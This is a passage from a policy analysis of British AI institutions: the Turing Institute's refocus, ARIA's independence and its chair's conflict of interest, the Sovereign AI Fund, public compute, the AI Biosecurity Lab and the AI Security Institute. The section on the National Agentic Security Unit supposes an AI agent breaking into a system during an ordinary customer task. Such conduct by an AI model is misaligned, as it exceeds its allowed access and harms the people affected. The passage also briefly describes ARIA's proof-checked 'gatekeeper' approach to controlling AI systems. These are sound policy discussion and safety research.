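| A clear, single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core | The institute had already ended or moved 78 projects by January 2026. In October the new chief executive named national resilience as its main focus. |
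| Stronger and more transparent governance and choice of priorities | Both the chief executive and the chair had left by early April 2026. No new rules for choosing projects are public. |
| The return of external scientific advice and scrutiny | No public details |
| Better engagement with key stakeholders, including places for them on the board | In September 2025 the trustees had said they wanted more defence and security expertise, including on the board. No resulting appointments are public. |
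| A value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC | Reviewers reported progress on value for money in November 2026. The terms of any framework are not public. |

Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift* reports that the trustees wanted more defence expertise. Adding it may only partly meet the fourth recommendation, because defence officials are just one group of stakeholders and the first panel had been more worried about universities outside the founding group, which felt shut out.

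George Williamson, the new chief executive, previously ran the government unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that the institute would focus mainly on national resilience, including protecting critical systems and detecting disinformation backed by foreign states (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). He also wants the institute to build small, nationally owned models for start-ups. He said he had seen no convincing evidence for industry estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

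The institute received better news on 30 November 2026. Reviewers found that it was making "positive progress" towards better value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). This was probably the independent assessment that UKRI had promised in April. The reviewers were praising the institute's direction. They could hardly have judged results, because the plan had been due only two months earlier and Williamson had been in charge for less than a year. Still, the finding makes UKRI less likely to withdraw its support, as some critics had wanted it to.

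### The case for a security mission

The best argument for concentrating on security is that the Turing was too small to do everything well. In 2023/24 it had £45 million to cover health, the environment, defence, public policy and basic research. Universities, hospitals and companies already work on medical AI, and researchers in that field can apply to many funders. A single university would struggle to build the long relationships with the armed forces and intelligence agencies that security research needs, but a national institute can maintain them on behalf of many universities.

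The five-year panel partly supported this view. It praised the institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which brings policymakers together with researchers from many fields, for doing work that others could not easily have done. Academics had been annoyed that the institute competed with universities, and concentrating on such work would also reduce that competition.

The argument about dependence on foreign technology grew stronger in June 2026, when the US government temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's top models. Williamson said defence, critical infrastructure and healthcare already rely on AI, and that Britain should not depend solely on systems that others could restrict or switch off. Someone has to work out how those services would cope without access, and companies that sell the models have little reason to do so.

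### What researchers feared losing

The argument that the Turing should do only what others cannot also supports work outside defence. The panel's examples of valuable work included the COVID-19 data lab and Project Bluebird, neither of which was a defence project. If the institute's strength is bringing together people who would not otherwise cooperate, hospitals and climate scientists need that as much as soldiers do. Critics quoted by Times Higher Education in September 2025 argued that the turn to defence was undermining Britain's hopes of becoming an AI power.

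Ethics and public policy were the most exposed areas, because the government is the natural user of such advice and may prefer not to hear it. The five-year panel called the institute's guidance for policymakers on the use of AI a significant achievement. Helen Margetts, a professor at Oxford, directed the institute's public policy programme until June 2025, according to Pearson's *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*. She left the post a month before Kyle's letter, so his demand does not explain her departure.

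Some of this work could have fitted the new mission under another name. A recent Turing report covered romance scammers' use of AI, and fraud is among the security risks that Kyle had assigned to AISI. How much the Turing loses will depend on how widely Williamson defines resilience. A broad definition could include hospitals, floods and power cuts, but it would also bring back the problem of too many projects, and the institute would again need a clear way of choosing between them.

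The five-year panel warned that defence partnerships could conflict with responsible innovation. Defence work could also make the institute less open, because researchers may be unable to publish sensitive findings and foreign colleagues may be unable to take part. Outside scientists would then have less to examine, although UKRI wants more external scrutiny. The panel's idea that a national institute represents the whole research community is also difficult to reconcile with work that much of that community cannot see.

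*The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D*, an opinion article on Lib Dem Voice, a site for Liberal Democrat supporters, proposed a separate defence AI institute with specialist oversight, which would leave the Turing's civil research alone. This would have protected the health and environment teams and made it easier to apply secrecy only where necessary. It would also have meant paying for a second set of managers, offices and security arrangements when Kyle wanted the Turing to cost the state less. Changing an existing charity was cheaper for the government, but much of the burden fell on the staff and projects that did not fit the new priorities.

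## How much independence does ARIA have, and who checks it?

Peter Kyle could press the Turing to change course because a government grant paid for its offices and executives. ARIA depends even more heavily on public money, but Parliament gave it legal protection that the Turing lacks. ARIA is modelled on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which gives individual programme managers unusual freedom to back risky technology.

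### What the Act gives and withholds

Under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, ministers cannot dissolve ARIA until 2032, ten years after the Act passed. Even then, they must first consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The Act does not guarantee ARIA's income. Ministers "may" give it grants and attach conditions to them, but the Act sets no minimum, so a government that disliked ARIA's work could leave it open with very little to spend.

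The Act also allows ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". This matters most when auditors assess whether ARIA has spent its money well, because a failed project is not in itself evidence of waste. Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, told MPs that the clause had helped ARIA in its dealings with the National Audit Office, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

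Ministers can give ARIA binding directions on national security grounds and demand almost any information it holds, including material it received in confidence. They also appoint the chair and the non-executive directors. But the chair proposes each new chief executive, and ministers can reject the proposal only for reasons of national security, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026).

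Freedom of information law, which lets anyone ask a public body for its documents, does not cover ARIA. MPs generally welcomed the agency but questioned this exemption, according to a 2021 House of Lords briefing on the bill. ARIA must still answer requests for environmental information. *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2025) is its reply to one about its duty to protect biodiversity. People can also ask ARIA's sponsor department, which is subject to the law, for its correspondence with ARIA, although officials can withhold some of it.

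### How much goes to AI

ARIA's budget for 2026/27 is £220 million. DSIT planned to raise it to £300 million in each of the next two years and £400 million in 2029/30, a total of £1.22 billion over four years. The agency's first budget was £800 million over five years, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025).

In 2025/26 ARIA spent £152.3 million, of which £128.5 million went on research and development. Four areas of work were mainly about AI.

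| Area | What it funds | Spending, 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Nature Computes Better | Cheaper and more efficient hardware for AI | £23.1m |
| Mathematics for Safe AI | Mathematical guarantees about AI systems, through the Safeguarded AI programme | £14.6m |
| AI Scientist | Twelve nine-month projects on AI that plans and runs experiments | £1.5m |
| Trust Everything, Everywhere | Ways for AI agents to deal with one another securely | £0.3m |
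| Total | | £39.5m |

That total is 31% of research spending, but the share depends on what counts as AI. Safe AI alone is 11%, while adding ARIA's work on robot bodies would raise the share to 44%. Hardware is likely to remain the largest part. In February 2026 ARIA announced £50 million for the Scaling Inference Lab, where start-ups will be able to test new AI chips in complete systems.

### From a thesis to funded teams

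ARIA recruits a programme director before it chooses a programme. It had 16 directors in September 2025, serving terms of three to five years. Each explores an "opportunity space", ARIA's term for an important field that few people are working on, and writes a thesis about what a few years of funding could achieve there. ARIA asked its second group of directors to develop at least one idea besides the one they arrived with.

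ARIA publishes each programme thesis and invites criticism. The programme director then asks ARIA's executives for a budget and permission to launch the programme, and opens a call for proposals. Outside reviewers comment on the bids, but the director recommends which to fund and the chief executive approves the choice. Ilan Gur, the chief executive until February 2026, told MPs about a case where reviewers backed the leading researcher in a field but the director preferred a junior researcher whose idea fitted the thesis better. EPSRC left the equivalent decision on SOFAIR and BOLD mainly to a panel.

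The government approved a single business case for the whole of ARIA, so the agency does not need permission from the Treasury or its own department, DSIT, for each programme. When ARIA needs cash, its finance team asks DSIT's finance team. DSIT's own largest grants, by contrast, had to go to the department's investment committee.

### Safeguarded AI

The Safeguarded AI programme shows how much freedom a director has. David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", designed it to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that limits the risks from other AI systems. ARIA wanted AI to have the kind of numerical safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

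In this method, experts write a model of the system an AI will control, such as a drug factory, and a specification of what must never happen in it. The AI proposes a way of running the factory, along with a mathematical proof that the plan meets the specification. A separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. However, the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the experts leave out a faulty valve, the proof does not cover it.

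Dalrymple divided the work into three parts. The first would build the language and software for writing models and checking proofs. The second would use advanced AI to help experts write the models and to train systems whose behaviour can be verified. The third would apply the results in industry. In one project, the University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca are studying how AI could safely control the manufacture of medicines. Spending on the Mathematics for Safe AI area rose from £2.3 million in 2024/25 to £14.6 million the next year.

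In June 2025 ARIA was offering £18 million to a single team to lead the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme, according to DevelopmentAid's listing of the call, *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). Five months later ARIA had dropped the plan. Companies' general-purpose models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, so he saw less value in paying for specialised systems and more in better tools that any capable model could use, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

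ARIA changed the programme again in 2026. It made cybersecurity the main application, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes the revised aim as an open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents can use to produce software and designs, along with proofs that the results meet their specifications.

ARIA was probably right to drop the £18 million award. A team hired in 2025 to build specialised models would have been competing with companies that spend far more, and a funder with slower procedures might have signed the contract anyway. But the public explanation for the change is ARIA's own interview with the director whose plan had gone out of date, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether ARIA should have seen the problem before it opened the call.

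### How ARIA stops work

Programme directors review their projects every quarter and rate each one red, amber or green. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs ARIA's Scaling Compute programme, decided within six months that two of his projects were not what he had thought, and ARIA moved to close them. ARIA can stop future payments on any of its research agreements with 60 days' notice. At the end of March 2026, these agreements were worth £514.1 million.

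ARIA also began annual reviews of whole programmes in 2025/26. It spent £31.7 million less than its limit that year, and it argues that an agency that can cancel projects should not try to use up its budget. But it added "too passive" management of its portfolio to its list of top strategic risks for the year. Clifford had told MPs in 2025 that ARIA was not yet moving money between programmes according to results.

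Allison Gardner, a Labour MP on the committee, objected to short programmes because a team doing something entirely new may need three years just to get its equipment working. Gur replied that a successful programme could lead to another. Clifford argued that if nobody else wanted to fund the work after three to five years, ARIA would have failed. His rule prevents researchers from depending on ARIA indefinitely, but it favours ideas that investors or other funders can recognise as promising within five years.

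### Who is watching

The board agrees ARIA's strategy and its appetite for risk but does not choose programmes. The government's chief scientific adviser is a member, and a DSIT director general attended three of the four meetings in 2025/26 as an observer. The National Audit Office gave ARIA's accounts a clean opinion in July 2026, which means it found the accounts accurate and the spending lawful, but it did not assess the research.

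Nobody outside ARIA's management can veto a project on ethical grounds. The board's ethics committee only advises. ARIA set up a separate committee of international experts for its climate cooling programme, which studies ways to deliberately lower the Earth's temperature. They can see all the project information, comment on proposals and voice their concerns in public without asking permission, but they cannot stop the work. Gur defended this arrangement by arguing that a committee with a veto would be cautious and settle for whatever all its members could accept.

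ARIA also has close links with AI companies. Max Jaderberg, a board member, is a senior executive at Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind is an unpaid partner that helps ARIA's researchers use AI tools, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is one of ARIA's advisers. Their experience is useful to an agency that funds new technology. ARIA publishes board members' interests, and Gur said the advisers have no role in governance and receive no confidential information.

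The committee found a gap in these rules a year before the Clifford case. In September 2025 the Conservative MP Kit Malthouse asked what prevented a programme director from joining an organisation they had funded. Gur said directors could not fund anything in which they had a financial interest, but that the policy on their next jobs was still being written. He hoped to have it ready for the next board meeting, about four weeks later.

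### The chair's second job

Clifford's term as chair ran until August 2030. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that he intended to work for Anthropic. Burnham had broken up DSIT ten days earlier, so a department that had just taken over ARIA had to handle the case. Officials assessed the conflict of interest under the government's code for board members and agreed safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company.

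Clifford's job at Anthropic became public on 2 September. He would manage the company's relations with governments outside North America and planned to remain ARIA's chair, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026). Two days later Onwurah wrote to Narayan, on behalf of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that the plan created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what protected ARIA's independence, what assessment officials had made, and how they would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the chair step out of certain decisions.

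Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Stan noted the Guardian's report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) linked the resignation to an MP's concern about the conflict.

Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied to Onwurah on 18 September that he had agreed to let Clifford stay until 6 November, under stricter conditions, to allow an orderly handover. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and Clifford had to withdraw from decisions on the wider AI sector that might give the company a disproportionate benefit. He also had to keep sensitive government information confidential and avoid using his position to raise Anthropic's profile. ARIA had to report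 to the department every fortnight on how it was applying these conditions.

The reply answered Onwurah's questions about safeguards and information. It named the code that officials had followed, but did not set out their assessment or explain why they thought the conflict manageable in August. It also gave no example of a conflict that would be too serious to manage, although that question is the most likely to matter in future cases. McDonald asked officials to look at ways of strengthening the department's rules on conflicts. He said the search for a new chair would begin during the handover, but no successor had been publicly named by early December 2026.

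Clifford had little direct influence over grants, because the board does not choose them. The greater risk was that, as chair, he could see plans and budgets before they were public and had access to ministers and officials, whom he would also be lobbying for Anthropic. Because nearly a third of ARIA's research money was going to AI, he would have had to leave the room often to follow the safeguards strictly. There is no public evidence that he misused his position.

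The internal check worked as officials intended, but the arrangement it produced lasted four days once it was public, ending because MPs and the press objected. They could object only because the appointment had been announced.

### Freedom or scrutiny

When Patrick Vallance stepped down as chief scientific adviser, before he became a minister, he urged MPs to "leave ARIA alone" and let its chief executive fail at some things. Officials who must defend every decision tend to choose projects that are easy to defend, and ARIA exists to fund projects that are harder to justify. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP who helped set up the body that became Innovate UK, the government's business innovation agency, told the committee that the agency had also started with a high tolerance of risk but lost it over time.

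ARIA's leaders also argue that exemption from freedom of information law has not made the agency secretive. For the climate cooling programme, it published proposals, contracts and answers to the public's questions. It also publishes a list of its procurement every quarter. The list for April to June 2026 includes an £8.3 million competition for partners on a neurotechnology programme and a £35,000 transcription software contract that ARIA awarded without competition (ARIA, 2026). Clifford said the agency had to limit its paperwork because of its size; it had 86 staff or fewer when he spoke.

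This defence is weak because ARIA chooses what to publish. It can release everything about a programme it is proud of and nothing about a dispute, and outsiders have no legal right to the rest. DARPA has to answer freedom of information requests in the United States, as Onwurah pointed out, and still funds risky research. Answering requests is less of a burden for DARPA because it is much larger, with a budget of about $4 billion a year. But ARIA's budget is due to almost double by 2029/30, which will weaken the argument from its small size.

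Concerns about waste have so far proved less serious than concerns about conflicts of interest. In 2025 Onwurah asked about a report that ARIA had spent only £16.5 million on research in two years. Gur answered that it had already committed about £400 million, and research spending rose nearly eightfold the following year. Staff and running costs fell from 46% of total spending to 16%. The money is reaching researchers, but most programmes are too young for anyone to know whether the research is any good.

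Some critics ask what Britain gains when ARIA funds work abroad. Narayan answered in June 2026 that more than 80% of ARIA's funding goes to teams based in Britain, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026). Foreign applicants have to convince ARIA that their work will benefit Britain, and Gur said seven organisations had set up British subsidiaries to take part in its programmes.

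The case for ARIA's independence is strongest in its choice of science. If MPs or officials had to approve each thesis, ARIA would soon resemble the funders it was meant to complement. That reasoning does not cover the chair's other employer or contracts awarded without competition, because secrecy about them does not make research bolder. Parliament could extend freedom of information law to those matters while exempting unfinished research. Ministers could also require the department to publish its assessment whenever a board member takes a job in a field that ARIA funds, which would have let MPs examine the Clifford arrangement in August.

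## What are the Sovereign AI Fund, the public supercomputers and the AI Biosecurity Lab for?

The government set up the Sovereign AI Fund and is expanding its public supercomputers so that Britain will depend less on foreign AI companies. The AI Biosecurity Lab is meant instead to protect people from disease outbreaks and biological attacks, and it will use American companies' models.

### What the fund buys

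Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the Sovereign AI Fund on 16 April 2026 at Wayve, a British self-driving company. She said it was meant to help more British AI companies grow and compete abroad, and to give the country "greater sovereign capability" in AI (Kendall, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026). The fund's £500 million is part of a £2.5 billion package for AI and quantum computing (Lewis Silkin, *Sovereign AI fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent*, 2026).

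The Sovereign AI Fund invests up to £20 million in a company in return for shares. It also offers start-ups up to a million GPU hours on the public supercomputers, contracts and awards of up to £10 million, and access to national datasets, as 150sec (2026) reported from the fund's website. The law firm Lewis Silkin puts the limit on share purchases at £10 million.

Other programmes under the same name give out grants or buy products. From April to June 2026 the fund offered grants of roughly £1 million to £9 million for AI datasets and automated laboratories. It also planned a "strategic assets" programme of up to about £160 million, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026). In a separate £100 million competition, start-ups bid to solve problems in public services such as NHS waiting lists, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition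 to back British AI companies to fix public services*. If the strategic assets programme and the competition both draw on the original £500 million, about £240 million is left for everything else, enough for 12 share purchases at the £20 million limit.

The government says an investment committee makes the fund's decisions, free from political interference, according to *Sovereign AI Fund*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Ministers still choose the fields it invests in, and in October 2026 they added robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing. They also announce the investments as national achievements, which may make it harder for them to accept that many start-ups fail.

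### The first investments

The fund's first investment was in Callosum, which is building AI infrastructure. By the time of *Chancellor Rachel Reeves' speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, the fund had bought shares in three companies and given six companies computing time.

Two investments from November 2026 show how much the fund's influence depends on the size of the company. Fractile, based in London and Bristol, designs chips meant to run AI faster and with less energy. It raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. Agon is building a "virtual battlefield" where armed forces can test AI systems cheaply. It raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*. Neither announcement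 gave the amount the fund invested. If it invested its £20 million limit, the fund would own about 6% of Agon but no more than 0.4% of Fractile.

The fund probably made little difference to whether Fractile got its money. Private investors, including Alphabet's growth fund CapitalG, were ready to back it, and a company worth £5 billion is not the early-stage start-up that ministers had described. Such a small stake also gives the state almost no power to keep the company British. Ministers can already block foreign takeovers on national security grounds under a 2021 law. The fund could matter more to Agon, where £20 million would be over a third of the round, though Agon had private backers too.

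The government, which owns part of Fractile, could also become its customer. In November 2025 it promised up to £100 million to act as "first customer" for British AI chips, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. A guaranteed buyer may help a new chip company more than a small investment, because customers are reluctant to be the first to rely on an unproven chip. But officials choosing the chips would be judging a company that the state partly owns, so the purchase needs to be separate from the fund.

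### How much the October Budget added

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Treasury listed an additional £60 million for the fund and £60 million for its research and development procurement scheme, which pays companies to develop products that public services need (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). According to Professional Security (2026), the Budget promised £140 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the fund. That is £20 million more than the two earlier amounts combined.

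techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), an analysis by the technology industry's trade body, puts the difference in procurement, with £80 million for the scheme instead of £60 million. Another possibility is that the Budget's figure includes a new chip design academy, which the Treasury had listed separately at £18 million. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, gave the whole £120 million to the fund and printed euros where the Treasury had pounds. The Treasury's own breakdown is the safest guide to the fund, which has £60 million more to invest. That would take its total to about £560 million.

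techUK called the sums modest by global standards. In its view the unusual part of the offer was the chance for a start-up to move from investment to a government contract. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) that the public sector had bought its cloud computing from large American companies for years. He has an interest in changing that, but the government can't build an independent industry with £60 million of shares while its much larger purchases go abroad. An industry commentator quoted by TechRound put public spending on technology at around £26 billion.

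### The public supercomputers

The government's AI Research Resource is a set of public supercomputers that researchers and start-ups can use for free. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each contains a GPU comparable to an H100, the chip BOLD uses as the unit for its computing goals. A smaller machine, Dawn, is in Cambridge.

There are several ways to get time on the public supercomputers. SOFAIR and BOLD have computing time attached to their grants. Start-ups can get it through Sovereign AI, and researchers can apply when the government or UKRI opens a call. Companies working with universities can now take part too, according to techUK's *UK Government launches 'AI for Science Strategy'*. All these users share the same machines, so someone in government has to decide how many hours each group gets. Six start-ups with a million hours each would use about an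 eighth of the hours Isambard-AI could supply in a year.

Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million GPU hours a year, if every chip ran day and night. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024 and one of the most capable of its time. Leading companies have since used far more computing power, so this comparison makes Isambard-AI look closer to them than it is.

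| Computing time | GPU hours | Share of Meta's 2024 run |
|---|---|---|
| The most one start-up can get through Sovereign AI | 1m | 3% |
| BOLD's first 18 months | 3m | 10% |
| Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8m | 100% |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 48m | 155% |

Repeating Meta's training run would take all of Isambard-AI's capacity for nearly eight months. BOLD could not repeat it even in ten times that long without many more chips.

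A lab can still train useful models with 3 million hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. In theory, BOLD could do that once, but it would have almost no time left for the failed experiments that come before a successful run, which DeepSeek's figure excludes. More realistically, it could train many small models that each test one idea, or adapt an existing open model to a new task. Both suit the labs' purpose, because a new training method has to work on small models before anyone will risk training a large one.

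The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030 and has committed £2 billion, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Highways Magazine's *Spending review £2bn AI action plan* reported that this money had to cover new university courses, fellowships and AI for public services as well as computers. If the expansion succeeds, and the twentyfold increase is measured from Isambard-AI's present size, the enlarged system could repeat Meta's 2024 run in about 12 days. By 2030 that run would be six years old, and researchers would still have to share the machines.

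### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The Treasury gave the new lab £100 million, out of £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The other £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and for medicines and vaccines against priority pathogens.

The AI Biosecurity Lab's first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up vaccine and treatment development, according to the government's announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. It will work with the public agencies for human health, animal health and defence science. The lab will mostly use AI models to defend against disease, whatever its origin, whereas AISI's biology work studies whether such models could help someone cause harm. AISI received an additional £120 million in the same package.

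The government wants the lab to be an independent non-profit organisation, with a scientific advisory committee and some money from philanthropists. It compared the lab's intended autonomy to AISI's, although AISI is part of a ministry. In the announcement, it did not name a director, a sponsor department or an opening date, or say how many years the £100 million must cover or who would appoint the board. Legal independence did not protect the Turing from Kyle's pressure. A lab with several funders would be harder to pressure, but only if no single funder paid for its staff and buildings.

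### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million in cash from the government. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing power and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits and technical support. Credits are prepaid use of a company's models, so the lab can't spend them on salaries, laboratory equipment or rent. Paul's *UK to build £300m AI 'biosecurity lab' to defend against future pandemics* gives a misleading total by adding them to the government's money.

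The credits also cost the companies less than their face value, because a company normally charges customers more than it spends on running a model. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that Anthropic spent more than $12 billion on its operations in one year. Even at face value, £100 million is about 1% of that. Anthropic would save little by withdrawing its support, but the lab might have to rebuild much of its work.

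The lab has good reasons to accept the offer. Both companies also promised "trusted access", which means the lab can use capable models that they do not offer to everyone. Companies restrict models that are good at biology because they can help people make weapons as well as vaccines, so a lab with only cash might not be able to buy the same access. Google DeepMind said its scientists would work with the lab and that it would look to provide similar access. Having more than one supplier gives the lab some protection if a company changes its terms.

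However, these companies' products are part of the threat. According to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that no company can deal with dangers such as new biological threats on its own, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has warned that such risks may soon emerge. Their warnings support the case for a public lab, but the lab will rely on the companies whose models its researchers may have to criticise.

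The conflict is more serious for some tasks than others. For a researcher using Anthropic's model to look for a vaccine, the company is an ordinary supplier that might raise prices or discontinue a product. But a researcher who discovers that the model gives dangerous advice on growing a virus has to report on a donor. The government wants the lab to improve resilience to risks "enabled by advances in AI", so some of its staff will probably have to do this. They could pass such findings to AISI, but its researchers also need access to the same companies' models.

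The government is also trying to attract the donors to Britain. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of Britain for its first permanent base outside the United States and Anthropic's plan to expand to 800 British staff. Matt Clifford praised the lab on Anthropic's behalf in October, during his handover as ARIA's chair. Nothing suggests that the companies have improperly influenced the lab's plans, but ministers who want their investment, models and goodwill have reason to avoid a public quarrel with them.

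A public lab can depend on these companies for tools if it has a written right to publish findings about donors' models without their approval, and enough cash to replace a supplier. Its researchers should also keep their data and software in a form that works with models from several companies. The government gave no such rules when it announced the lab, and no end date for the credits. The lab also needs a fallback, because its credits would be useless during another American block like the one in June 2026.

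### The other new bodies

The AI Economics Institute studies how AI affects productivity, jobs, companies and the distribution of income. Reeves announced it in her Mais Lecture, an annual speech in London, according to AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*. Its staff will collect data on who uses AI, study particular occupations and groups of workers, and build models of the whole economy, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*.

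The October package gave the institute an additional £23 million over three years, or £7.7 million a year. The Treasury also spoke of £10 million a year for understanding AI's effects on work, so the institute may already have had a little over £2 million a year. It began as a joint unit of the Treasury and DSIT, and DSIT's abolition left it unclear which department would take over DSIT's half. The institute's researchers have a direct route to the people who set taxes and budgets, but an economist there who found that AI was destroying jobs faster than ministers had admitted would be working for those ministers. The strategy Reid saw, of building AI institutions outside existing departments, fits the biosecurity lab much better than this institute.

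Much less is known about the National Agentic Security Unit. Agents are AI systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and running software. The Budget allocated £40 million for the unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". The Treasury had not mentioned it in its list four days earlier. The idea may have come from plans for AI incident response that *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 13 October.

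The unit's purpose depends on what "rogue" means. If a criminal directs an AI agent to attack a bank, the police and the National Cyber Security Centre already have a role. If an agent breaks into a system while doing an ordinary task for a customer, investigators need the developer's records, and probably the model itself, to find out why. The Budget's one-line description does not specify which of these cases the unit will handle, where in government it will sit or whether it can compel companies to cooperate. Without the power to compel them, it would investigate only the incidents that companies chose to report in detail.

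### Should Britain build its own model?

Kendall says in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, warned before the Budget that the country risked "becoming a vassal state". The government has so far responded by buying stakes in British companies and expanding public computing. Some people want it to go further and pay for a British AI model.

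The most concrete proposal came from the Turing, which set out a roadmap for an open-weight model in November 2026. Anyone can download such a model's trained weights and run it on their own computers, so its developer cannot switch it off. The roadmap followed Williamson's call in October for small, nationally owned models.

The more familiar objection is cost. The commentator quoted by TechRound argued that Britain would never outspend American companies and should concentrate on "safe, trusted and specialised applied AI". The Sovereign AI Fund could pay for a single training run, though. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, Meta's 2024 run would cost about £46 million and DeepSeek's own about £4 million. But a national model would also need a large team and a great deal of data, and the government would have to replace it every year or so as better ones appeared, which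 would be much harder to afford.

The objection on quality is harder to answer. A hospital or start-up will compare a British model with the best one it can get, and it can already download capable foreign models for free. No foreign government or company can take away a downloaded copy, so much of the protection against being cut off comes from the weights being open, whoever trained them. A British model that performed worse would add little for these users, and the government might be tempted to make public services use it anyway.

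Supporters can reply that foreign companies may stop releasing their weights, and that users can't easily check how a foreign developer trained a model or whether it contains hidden faults. A British team could publish its data and methods, and would keep the skills to build another model if foreign ones became unavailable. These are reasons to build a modest model for defined uses, such as processing sensitive records on a department's own computers, but not to build a rival to the largest American systems.

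SOFAIR is already building an open-source model with public money, so a separate one from the Turing could compete with it for the same researchers and supercomputers. It would be better for SOFAIR to test new designs and for the Turing to adapt the best available open model, British or foreign, for public services and security. The government could also offer tax relief to companies that publish their models. techUK, whose members would benefit from a tax credit, cited an estimate by the research company Public First that it would raise spending on open-source AI research in Britain from £694 million to £871 million a year. The Budget did not include the credit.

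## Who runs and pays for the AI Security Institute?

No law guarantees AISI's autonomy, although the government has offered the planned AI Biosecurity Lab the same kind of autonomy. Ministers set the institute up without an Act of Parliament. They have since changed its name and emphasis and moved it to another department, which pays for it from its own budget.

### From taskforce to security institute

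Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute's forerunner in June 2023 to build a research team inside government that could judge the risks of the most advanced AI. It was called the Foundation Model Taskforce, then the Frontier AI Taskforce. A minister told an MP early on that DSIT had 14 researchers in the taskforce, according to Parallel Parliament. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit on AI risks in November 2023. Companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", he later said in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026.

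When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he told the Munich conference that its staff were "not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counted as bias, because they were scientists and not politicians (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Other parts of DSIT would deal with bias, through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI and work on checking that AI systems are safe to adopt. DSIT no longer exists, and the Cabinet Office did not mention the work on bias in its fact sheet on the department's abolition.

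In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) announced the main addition, a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on threats such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also wanted the institute to work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists, the National Cyber Security Centre and the intelligence agencies, and he told it to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. He mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had surprised the industry only weeks earlier.

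Accounts differ on how much changed. Kyle said the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had. Ian Hogarth, the chair, said the focus had been on security "from the start", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The announcement disappointed the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI benefit society. The remit stayed wider than the word "security" suggests. Kyle kept research on whether people could lose control of AI systems, and in June 2026 the institute was still studying how AI could influence people's views and how society could adapt to widespread use of AI.

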